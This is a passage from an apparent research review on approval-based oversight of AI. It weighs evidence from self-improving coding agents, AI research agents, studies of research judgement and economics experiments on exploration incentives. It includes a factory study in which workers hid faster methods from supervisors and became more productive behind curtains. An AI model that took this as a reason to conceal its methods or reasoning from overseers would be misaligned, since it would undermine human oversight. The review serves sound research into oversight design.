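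The predictions correlated only weakly with measured results (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.34). Even so, with the language model GPT-4o, the method reached 87.0% on new tasks from HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. A search based on the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 85.1% with the same number of tests. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the two may be equally good. A version that used only the parent's score reached 84.2%, and its gap from 87.0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

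The formula predicted a change's immediate effect and ignored what its descendants might achieve. The search that used it didn't fall behind the one that used clades, which suggests that immediate effects weren't a seriously deceptive guide. The searches may have been too short, or the tasks too easy, for a long detour to matter.

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, used a language model as the judge. It reads the code of two agents and says which is better, without seeing any tasks or results. A formula turns these comparisons into a strength $\theta$ for each agent, so that the chance of agent $i$ beating agent $j$ is

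$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

The search then favors parents that rank high with the judge, have good test scores and have been picked few times before. Having the judge compare a new agent with ten others cost about $0.44, while testing the agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.

In one search, the judge gave its highest rating to an agent even though several others had higher test scores. The search built on this agent, and one of its children became the best agent of the run. Approval can therefore encourage useful exploration when the overseer recognises the value of a change that hasn't yet raised the score. Fu and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often a judge does this.

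The judge also caught misleading test scores. In one search on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of 50 tasks but averaged only 28.1% on the full set, slightly below the first agent's 29.2%. The agent the judge preferred solved 18 of 50 but averaged 36.7% on the full set. The judge had seen in the code that the top-scoring agent's main improvement was off by default, so it probably did nothing.

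The judge's ranking of 20 agents had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores on the full set. This measures how well the judge recognised agents that were already good, whereas Wang and colleagues measured which agents would have good descendants. The judge was also a stronger model than the one doing the tasks. A weaker judge ranked the 20 agents almost as well overall, but its ordering of its own top five was no better than chance. The TerminalBench comparison included only one search for each judge and one without a judge. The search without a judge made no progress on the full set.

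*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removed test scores from the search completely. In each generation of its system, ELITE, the agent's language model proposes seven improvements and implements each one separately. It then reads the results, decides which improvements fit together, and writes them into a single new agent. A program checks that the agent runs, but nobody measures how well it solves tasks until the search is over.

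The next table shows averages over three runs with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The Darwin and Huxley searches selected agents by their results on SWE-bench Pro. None of the searches used the other two sets.

| Search | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
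| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

Judged on SWE-bench Pro alone, ELITE would look slightly less capable than the others, trailing by no more than three points, but it did better on the other two sets. The searches that used test scores gained more than 26 points on the tasks used for selection but almost nothing elsewhere.

In a run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, two of ELITE's five updates had lowered the score, but the search continued and finished at 86.7%. A search without access to the score can't reject an update for lowering it, but it also can't identify which of those updates won't lead to later gains. Without the checks that each agent runs, the final score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, about where the search had started.

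These results suggest that requiring approval need not greatly reduce what an agent achieves when a capable model can see from the code why a change would help. For example, one of the improvements ELITE adopted tells the agent whether a command succeeded, and a programmer would immediately see why that is useful. None of the three papers shows how a judge would treat an improvement that is as hard to understand as AlphaGo's Move 37.

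Some searches fail no matter who chooses what to explore. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) let a language model decide when to explore and when to refine what it had. Its scores rose by 15 to 39 points on four text-based games but did not improve on NLE, a much harder one. Zhou attributes the NLE result to uninformative feedback and the model's own limits. Zhou also cites work in which agents improved by such searches did no better than the original agent given more attempts.

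### Research agents with few limits

In the coding experiments, a program decided which agents to keep. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left most decisions to the agent. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one in a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing time for experiments and full web access.

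The original authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the authors' own. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, after small tests that couldn't show whether those aims were achievable. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would help.

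The agents had plenty of time and budget to explore. In pilot runs they had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers blocked them from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a second AI agent judged the exploration sufficient. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours, when early results looked good. Both agents spent less than half their budgets for model calls.

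The agents didn't change their approach in response to feedback either. They had other AI systems review their drafts, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, almost all the same problems appeared.

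No person approved or rejected individual steps, so strict supervision during the project can't explain why the agents explored so little. They may have lacked the judgement to tell a bad idea from a weak test of a good one. Their earlier training may also have taught them to prefer quick, visible results, as the critics would suspect. The study can't separate these explanations, since it didn't vary how the models were trained. It also covered only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers.

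Agents have done better on research tasks where a program could measure their success. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at such tasks, including speeding up the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In these tasks, an agent can try a change and keep it if the score improves.

Much AI research offers no such score, so an agent has to decide for itself which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when an approach has failed and it should start again. The agents working on personas and tables proposed sensible hypotheses, but they judged evidence poorly and were bad at recognizing when an approach had failed. Agents can apparently use freedom well when a score shows whether an idea worked, but much less well when they have to judge that themselves.

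### What a direct test would hold constant

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors are supervised. People choose the tasks, a program scores the agents, and high-scoring agents get more descendants. The greedy version uses the same scores and differs only in giving low-scoring agents fewer chances to produce descendants. Its poor results are a reason to give low-scoring agents more chances, whether the score comes from approval or something else. They don't show whether a search does better with approval, with test results or with no overseer.

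One comparison by Ren and colleagues comes closer. An agent still produced seven modified versions of itself, but the search kept one version instead of combining them. When a language model chose the version without test results, the final agent solved 83.3% of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro. When the choice was based on scores from 30 of those tasks, it solved 91.7%. On the two sets not used in the search, the final agent solved 68.0% and 64.0% of tasks when the language model chose, and 70.0% and 62.0% when the choice was based on test scores.

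Choosing without test results therefore lowered scores by about 8 points on the familiar tasks and made no clear difference on the others. Each figure comes from a single run. The search also discarded six of the seven versions in every generation, so it is unknown whether any of them would have led to better versions later.

A direct test would compare three searches that differ only in where the scores come from. In one, an overseer would score each change before it ran. In another, a program would score the results, and in the third, the scores would be random. All three would start with the same agent and language model, and would have the same number of changes, total budget and rule for choosing parent agents from their scores. The budget matters because a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive cost about $10,000. Researchers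 would then compare the final agents on tasks that none of the searches had used.

Researchers would also have to develop a random sample of rejected changes for several generations to count how many would have led to improvements later. They could then compare the best descendants of these changes with those of the changes the overseer accepted.

Even this would test approval only as a way of choosing between agents. In all the self-improving systems described here, the language model stays the same, so a low score doesn't make it less likely to propose similar changes later, whereas training on approval would. To measure that effect, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different kinds of score, then give each copy the same freedom and see what it tries.

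## Can judges tell a promising research direction from a dead end?

Judges can tell them apart to some extent, but not reliably. Experienced researchers often disagree when comparing proposals. When other researchers carried out 43 ideas that experts had already scored, the original scores only weakly predicted the quality of the finished work. The clearest mistake was overrating ideas that sounded good. It is less certain whether judges also underrate ideas because they are unfamiliar, and studies of human reviewers have produced conflicting results.

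### Agreement, accuracy and bias

Studies of research judgement measure three things. Agreement is how often a judge prefers the same proposal as other judges. Accuracy is how often the preferred proposal does better when carried out. Bias against the unfamiliar is how much lower a judge scores an unfamiliar proposal than a familiar one that would turn out equally well. If ten engineers all reject the noisy light detector in the lidar project, and it would have halved the cost of the sensor, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. The critics' argument is about accuracy and bias.

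Agreement puts only loose limits on accuracy. Suppose two judges compare many pairs of proposals, one proposal in each pair is really better, and the judges agree on a share $A$ of the pairs. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+A}{2}.$$

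A more exact figure requires an assumption about their mistakes. If both judges are right with the same probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent, then

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

### How often judges agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how much AI safety researchers agree when scoring research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring the proposals for each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

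Before the discussions, researchers agreed with members of the other pair on 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which reached 68% only among revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of them.

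The next table converts these figures into accuracy, using the two formulas above and assuming that the researchers do better than chance.

| Judgements | Agreement | Possible average accuracy | Accuracy if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 23.5–76.5% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 16–84% | 80% |
| The 92 pairs in the test | 77% | 11.5–88.5% | 87% |

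The last column is probably too generous, because researchers in one field read the same papers and share opinions about what works. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the judges' real accuracy is unknown.

AI judges matched the researchers' preferences less often. Of the models Baig and colleagues tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, and the weakest in about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers.

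The models and the researchers weren't tested under quite the same conditions. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had conferred before answering, while the models had not. One of the test's developers agreed it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Another reader calculated that each researcher had spent about ten minutes per proposal, far less than an overseer might spend on an important decision. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

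The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions told judges not to. In pairs written for the same question, their explanations suggested that the question had driven the choice 42% of the time. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though with only 18 pairs, that is about three more correct choices. Still, a judge who rewards the most direct answer to the stated question will tend to give detours low scores, including productive ones.

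### Ideas before and after someone tried them

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared judgements of ideas with judgements of the finished work. An earlier study had asked experts to score ideas for research on language models, some from human experts and some from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each received an idea chosen at random within a topic they knew, spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out, and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

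The table shows average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Experts had expected the AI ideas to be 1.17 points more effective than the human ones, but after the experiments the AI ideas scored 0.66 points lower. That gap could be due to chance, since there were only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. But the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant on all four measures. Poor execution probably doesn't explain the larger drop, because reviewers rated the two groups about equally on code quality and on how faithfully the code followed the idea.

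The experts erred by approving too much, as Hubinger feared. They overrated the AI's proposals by nearly two points but judged people's proposals about right on three of the four measures. This matters for approval-based oversight because the overseer judges steps that an AI proposes. The AI's proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better, but they may also be better at making weak ideas sound good.

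Most evidence on reviewing can't show what rejected projects would have achieved, because funders usually carry out only the projects they approve. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas for execution at random within each topic instead of choosing the most promising. They found that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and that the AI ideas experts found more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting once finished. A cut-off based on the first scores would therefore have discarded some of the better projects.

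But the ideas had to be feasible within three months, and reviewers scored each project on its own results. An idea that failed but made a later success possible would have counted as a failure. The study therefore measures how well experts predict the result of a single project, and provides little evidence about whether they can recognize ideas that make later successes possible.

Some newer tests also compare an AI's judgement with results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model chose and interpreted the experiments, but the same coding agent ran them for every model, to separate judgement from programming skill. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, and a model's score depended on how much computing it needed to match the best human attempt at each one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as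 the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

That is a much better result than any model achieved on TASTE. The two tests used different problems and mostly different models, but the contrast is a reason not to treat agreement with researchers as a measure of good judgement. The models in Sherburn's test also had an easier job than an overseer who gives approval, because they saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next. Their problems also had a score, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents judged evidence badly on research questions without one. One of TASTE's developers wrote in the discussion that it is uncertain how well judgement learned on research with clear scores will carry over to research without them.

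OpenAI has a test, Bio-Probe, that is closer to approval. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of it. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results from biology experiments, so the model can't have read them during training. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test measures accuracy directly, but 21 results are too few to show whether a model is worse at judging unfamiliar hypotheses than familiar ones.

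Researchers who want a larger sample can use citations as a stand-in for results. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, which tests whether models can predict which untried approaches will succeed. It ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations. This makes thousands of papers usable without expert labels, but citations depend partly on what other researchers already find interesting, so a model's score reflects partly its accuracy about results and partly its agreement with other researchers.

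### Do reviewers mark down the unfamiliar?

In the best-known experiment on this question, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran a real grant competition at a medical school with 150 proposals. They randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which gave 2,130 scores. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of subject keywords in each proposal that had never appeared together in earlier publications. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Evaluators also scored proposals close to their own expertise more harshly, so an overseer who knows the field well may not be more generous with approval.

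Randomly assigning evaluators makes the finding about expertise fairly secure, since experts and non-experts scored the same proposals. The finding about novelty is harder to interpret because novelty is a trait of the proposals themselves, and the highly novel ones may have been worse on average. To establish a bias, researchers would have to fund novel and conventional proposals with the same scores and compare the results.

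Teplitskiy, Peng, Blasco and Lakhani (2022) found the opposite pattern at journals in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, a later study of more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. They rated a manuscript as more novel if it cited more unusual combinations of journals. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth.

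The two studies looked at judgements made at different stages. Evaluators of grant proposals had to guess what would happen, like an overseer giving approval, while journal reviewers could read the results. Perhaps people distrust an unfamiliar idea until they see that it worked. But the studies also covered different fields and measured novelty differently, so timing may not be why their results differ.

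Citation data suggest that penalizing novelty would discourage some influential research. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied papers published in 2001 and found that citation counts varied more among highly novel papers than among others. Highly novel papers were more likely to end up among the most cited 1% and to inspire later papers that were themselves highly cited, but they were less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. A judge who checks predictions against early results, or a model trained on how quickly papers gather citations, could therefore learn to underrate the work that matters most later.

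There is little evidence on how AI judges treat novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues in which AI reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. This doesn't show that AI judges penalise novelty. A judge that assessed only validity would give a plan no extra credit for being original, but would probably approve a month of careful measurements on the noisy detector.

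### Five approvals in a row

A long detour may need approval several times. If it needs $k$ separate approvals, and the overseer gives each one with probability $p$, it survives with probability

$$p^k.$$

The safety researchers' 68% agreement implies an accuracy of 80% if their mistakes were independent. If an overseer approves each step of a productive detour with that probability, a detour that needs five approvals has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of getting them all. The researchers' agreement before discussion implies an accuracy of only 62%, which would lower that chance to 9%.

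Repeated approval also removes idle detours. Suppose an agent proposes 100 detours, of which 10 are productive and 90 idle, and the overseer judges each step correctly 80% of the time. After one approval, 8 productive detours and 18 idle ones remain. After five approvals, about 3 productive ones remain and almost certainly no idle ones. The overseer has prevented nearly all the wasted work but lost two thirds of the productive detours.

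Real approvals aren't independent, so if an overseer approves each of five steps 80% of the time, the share of detours that get all five approvals could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the overseer approves every step of the detours they understand and rejects every step of the others. It is zero if every detour contains one step that looks bad and the overseer always rejects that step.

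The first approval is often the hardest to get. After a month with the noisy detector, the engineers have measurements, and a pattern in the noise would be a good reason to approve a second month. An overseer who approves the first step half the time and each later step 90% of the time also lets about 33% of these detours through, but stops most of the others at the first step. Early results can also make approval harder to get. In the wall example, the learner is further from the goal after two steps than when it started, so an overseer who can't see the wall has more reason to stop it.

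An agent might also ask again after a rejection. With three independent chances at each of the five approvals, a productive detour would survive 96% of the time. This works only if the overseer's errors are random. An overseer that generally distrusts noisy parts would probably reject the third request too.

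## Do people explore less when visible progress is rewarded?

People tend to explore less when early setbacks reduce their pay or lead to awkward questions. In one lab experiment, people who earned a share of their profits from the start found the best business strategy about half as often as people who earned a share of only their later profits. In a Chinese phone factory, workers hid faster methods from their supervisors, and production lines became more productive when put behind curtains. But neither experiment tested approval directly, and closer monitoring has raised productivity in other workplaces.

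### Paying someone to try an unknown mountain

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) works out how an owner should pay a worker to try an untested method. In each of two periods, the worker can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but one success shows that it is better than the known method. The owner sees successes and failures but not which method the worker used, and can't pay less than zero.

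Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, turned this model into a game about prospecting for gold. A known mountain yields 100 nuggets half the time. An unknown mountain has a 35% chance of being rich. If it is rich, it yields 100 nuggets every time, and if not, it yields nothing. Each period costs the prospector 0.25 nuggets on the known mountain and 0.75 on the unknown one. Staying at home costs nothing and yields nothing.

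A prospector who stays on the known mountain can expect 100 nuggets over the two periods. One who tries the unknown mountain, and goes back to the known one if it turns out to be empty, can expect

$$35 + 35 + 0.65 \times 50 = 102.5.$$

Exploring is slightly better overall, but it brings in 15 fewer nuggets in the first period. So whether the prospector explores depends on how the owner pays. The table shows the prospector's expected earnings after costs.

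| Plan | 10% of all gold | 10% of second-period gold only |
|---|---|---|
| Known mountain twice | 9.50 | 4.50 |
| Stay at home, then known mountain | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Unknown mountain, then known one if it was empty | 9.08 | 5.58 |

A prospector who is paid a share of all the gold earns the most by staying on the known mountain. If the share covers only the second period's gold, exploring is best, because an early failure doesn't reduce the prospector's pay and the prospector can still earn something from what they learned. To make exploring the best choice with a share of all the gold, the owner would have to pay 27% of it.

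Manso looks for the cheapest contract that makes exploring worthwhile. The contract can pay a separate bonus for each sequence of results. A bonus encourages exploration if an explorer is more likely to earn it than someone who sticks to the known method.

| Result | Known mountain twice | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first period | 50% | 35% |
| Failure in the first period | 50% | 65% |
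| Two successes | 25% | 35% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 32.5% |

The owner's best contract rewards late success and doesn't punish early failure. It has no bonus for early success, because that would push the prospector towards the known mountain. It pays for two successes in a row, which explorers achieve more often. It also pays for a success after a failure, because otherwise a prospector who failed would stay at home in the second period.

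A bonus for failing early would also favor explorers, but someone who stayed at home would collect it every time. In Manso's model, the owner should consider such a bonus only when early failure is stronger evidence of exploring than two successes are. Here it is weaker evidence, because exploring makes an early failure 1.3 times as likely and two successes 1.4 times as likely.

If the owner can only promise pay for one period at a time, encouraging exploration costs more and is sometimes impossible. By Manso's formula, it is impossible in the gold game. A bonus for success in the first period favors the known mountain, and a bonus for failure favors staying at home. The prospector is much like the myopic learner in front of the wall, because the payoff from exploring comes too late to affect the choice.

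But the owner has this difficulty only because the prospector's choice is hidden. Manso points out that an owner who could see the choice perfectly wouldn't need to pay by results. An overseer who gives approval sees the proposed step and could give a high score to trying the unknown mountain, but has to judge the odds well to do so. Leaving aside the small costs, exploring is worthwhile if the chance that the mountain is rich is above one third. If the true chance is 35% but the overseer estimates it at 20%, the overseer will mark the step down.

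### The lemonade stand

Unlike in the gold game, participants in Ederer and Manso's main experiment weren't told the odds. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price, and the lemonade's colour and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager, who had never tried another location, recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade at the school. Moving to the school without changing the recipe and price earned less than following the letter, so the first attempts there usually looked like a mistake.

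The researchers randomly assigned 144 people to three kinds of pay. Profits and wages were in francs, a laboratory currency, with each franc worth one US cent.

| Pay | At the school in the last period | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% | 102 |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% | 51% | 96 |
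| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | over 80% | 82% | 111 |

People paid a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more, but less carefully. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other groups, and only 55% kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid a share of later profits. Removing the penalty for early failure helped, and adding a reward for eventual success helped further.

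The threat of dismissal undid much of this benefit. Another group also earned half of the later profits, but the experiment ended early for anyone who made less than 800 francs in the first ten periods, a target they could reach without exploring. Of those who met the target, 45% finished at the school. The share was 65% when people who missed the target received 250 francs in compensation. An overseer who stops a project after a poor start may similarly discourage people from exploring.

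These results came from hour-long sessions, and the researchers chose a task in which the best strategy was far from the obvious one, as it was in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Participants might have taken their pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy, so Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people two of the schemes and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. The effect remained, with 69% of those paid a share of later profits finishing at the school, compared with 39% of those paid a share of all profits. A larger replication in Shanghai and Massachusetts was still running in March 2026, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their experiments.

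In the gold game, tolerating early failure was a mistake when the unknown mountain was very unlikely to be rich. When it had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of 30 people tried it first if paid a share of later gold only, compared with 9 of 30 if paid a share of all gold. The owner's expected profit was 91 nuggets when paying for later gold only and 87 when paying for all of it. When the chance was only 5%, the owner made 59 nuggets by paying for later gold only and 76 by paying for all of it, mainly because many people stayed at home in the first period when they were paid only for later gold.

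Strong rewards for results don't always discourage new ideas. In *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance*, Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020) ran a contest with a large life sciences company. A single prize for the best innovation led to more novel work than the same money split among the ten best. Contestants lost no money for a bad week along the way, whereas lemonade sellers with a share of all profits earned less in every bad period.

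### Curtains in a phone factory

In the lemonade experiment, a computer measured profits. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied what happens when supervisors watch the work itself, at a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 employees. Managers could see across the whole floor, and the colour of each person's hat showed their role and rank.

Bernstein first had three Chinese-born students take ordinary jobs on the lines for a month without revealing who they were. Other workers soon taught them faster ways to do their tasks and told them not to use these when a manager came by. One task was to put bar-code stickers on metal covers, fit the covers to circuit boards and scan the codes. The official procedure required workers to handle each sticker and board separately and scan the codes at the end. The workers instead scanned the stickers while they were still on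 the roll, then applied them with one hand, which one student judged at least four times as fast. They went back to the official way when an inspector was nearby, and output fell on lines that managers were watching.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from using the faster methods or from hiding them. They said explaining an improvement took too much effort. A former line leader told the researchers that managers wanted data on the value of a new method, which workers had no way to produce. The managers were checking steps against an official procedure, like a grader that gives no credit for a correct calculation if it isn't in the reference solution.

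In the five-month experiment, Bernstein had curtains hung around some of the lines and compared them with lines that stayed in view. The screened lines became 10 to 15% more productive. Bernstein's explanation is that privacy let workers use their unofficial methods openly among themselves, try further changes and solve problems together, with fewer distractions.

Only part of that gain comes from exploration. Workers had already discovered many of the faster methods while their managers could see them, and the curtains mainly let them use these methods all the time. Only a few lines had curtains, and fewer interruptions might have raised output even if nobody had tried anything new. There is some evidence that observation also stops people from trying things. A summary of Bernstein's later article *The Transparency Trap* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) reports that employees who feel exposed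 sometimes stop experimenting altogether.

### Watching actions or watching results

Managers could no longer see how workers on the screened lines made the phones, but they still counted the finished phones. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows mathematically why an employer can gain from this arrangement.

Suppose a company asks an engineer to choose between two lasers, A and B. Each is equally likely to be the right one. Half of all engineers are able. An able engineer always recognises when A is right, but can only guess when B is right. Other engineers always guess. The engineer doesn't know whether they are able, but wants the company to think they are.

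If the company sees only whether the choice worked, the engineer has every reason to follow their own judgement. Able engineers are then right 75% of the time and others 50%, so the company has a 62.5% chance of getting the right laser. A success raises the company's estimate that the engineer is able from 50% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to 40%.

If the company also sees which laser the engineer chose, the engineer no longer gives honest advice. Suppose the company expects engineers to follow their own judgement. The table shows the probability it would then assign to the engineer being able.

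| | A was right | B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer chose A | 67% | 50% |
| Engineer chose B | 0% | 50% |

Choosing A never looks worse than choosing B and sometimes looks much better, so even an engineer who thinks B is better will choose A. At best, the resulting choice ignores the engineer's judgement and is right half the time, and the company learns nothing about which engineers are capable.

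The result depends on assuming that the company can't sign a long-term contract that pays for results, that the engineer cares only about reputation, and that one choice is much more typical of able people than the other. If engineers have some idea of their own ability, the pressure to conform is weaker, but Prat finds that the main results still hold. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that seeing results can also hurt the employer when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The expert may then choose whatever is most likely to be right, even when the less likely option would be safer.

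In approval-based oversight, the overseer judges actions and never their results, and observing actions is what causes trouble in Prat's model. The noisy light detector would be a poor choice for an engineer who wants to look competent, however likely they privately think it is to work.

Observation can also improve work. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) sent consultants to randomly chosen textile plants in India to introduce better management practices, many of which involved recording defects and machine breakdowns and reviewing the figures regularly. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The programme changed many things at once, so monitoring can't explain the whole gain. It also mainly tracked problems with the cloth and the machines, which is closer to watching results than to watching each worker's movements.

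Manso proves that exploration requires feedback on results. In the gold game, a prospector who doesn't learn how much gold the unknown mountain yielded can't use that result to decide whether to go back. Spending two periods there yields 70 nuggets on average, and spending one period on each mountain yields 85. Staying on the known mountain yields 100, so without feedback the prospector has no reason to explore.

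### How far the comparison goes

These studies support the critics' prediction that approval-based oversight discourages exploration, but they don't show how large the effect would be in AI systems, because people and trained systems respond to different things. Workers expect to face the same supervisor tomorrow. The phone workers kept to the slow procedure partly to avoid a scolding, and Prat's engineer gives bad advice to protect a reputation. Neither motive applies under myopic optimisation, where a system learns only from the score for its present step. The overseer could still create an incentive like the engineer's by giving higher scores to proposals that sound like an expert's.

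Other differences could make the effect larger in AI systems. Lemonade sellers who received a share of all profits knew that a better location would earn them more later, and 40% of them ended up at the school. A myopically trained seller would not be rewarded for those later profits, and would learn to try the school only if the overseer approved of the move in advance. The phone workers could also keep using their faster methods when nobody was looking, which an AI system can't do if an overseer scores every step during training.

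Rewarding visible progress discourages human exploration partly because people dislike risk. Among lemonade sellers who were paid a share of all profits, the half who were more cautious on a separate test explored less and were less likely to end up selling at the school. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and gives no extra weight to avoiding losses, so this part of the effect may not carry over to AI systems.

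## How large could the cost become for systems that outrun their overseers?

Nobody has measured how much capability these systems would lose, and informed guesses range from very little to nearly all of it. Steven Byrnes doubts that a powerful AI trained through approval could do anything significant. MONA's developers expect some loss, but think such an agent could still be far more capable than people. Much of the disagreement is about whether developers can keep the overseer stronger than the agent, and whether anyone can check the finished work.

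Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, gives three reasons to expect a very large cost. (He added "MONA" to the title in 2025, when the method got that name.) His argument is about AI that keeps learning by trial and error, as he thinks the human brain does over a lifetime, and he warns that it might not apply to language models. He thought the cost might be zero or even negative for the AI of 2023, which wasn't very good at figuring things out. He also worried that there were good answers to his objections and he hadn't looked hard enough for them.

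### An auditor who missed the project

Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but to know whether it is, the auditor would have to understand aerospace engineering, metallurgy and the design so far. Unlike the AI, she hasn't been working on the project all along.

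In Byrnes's account, the AI cares only about its score, so the auditor has to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million that look much like it. Seeing that a good proposal is reasonable isn't enough. As an invented example, suppose one proposal in 1,000 would advance the project and the auditor judges 99% of proposals correctly. Out of 1,000 proposals, she approves the useful one and about ten useless ones, so an approved proposal has only a 9% chance of being useful. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the auditor ran it herself.

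The calculation depends heavily on what the AI tends to propose. If one proposal in five is useful, the same auditor's approvals are right 96% of the time. A language model trained on a lot of engineering text will mostly propose what engineers would do. MONA's coding agent also kept writing varied tests, although nobody rewarded variety. So the bolt example is more worrying for an AI that gets most of its habits from approval training than for one that already has good habits when that training starts.

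The auditor could also catch up on the project. Byrnes accepts that this would help, but says that in the extreme she would be redoing the work. If each audit meant redoing everything up to that step, an average audit in a project of $N$ steps would cost about $N/2$ steps of work. Auditing a share $f$ of the steps would then cost

$$\frac{fN}{2}$$

times as much as the project. With 1% of steps audited, that doubles the cost of a 200-step project, while for 10,000 steps the audits cost 50 times as much as the project itself. Reading a record is much cheaper than redoing the work, so real audits should cost less. Developers also pay for them mainly during training, since the trained AI can carry out its unaudited steps automatically. Paul Christiano has argued that an overseer ten times as expensive to run as the agent is affordable if it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

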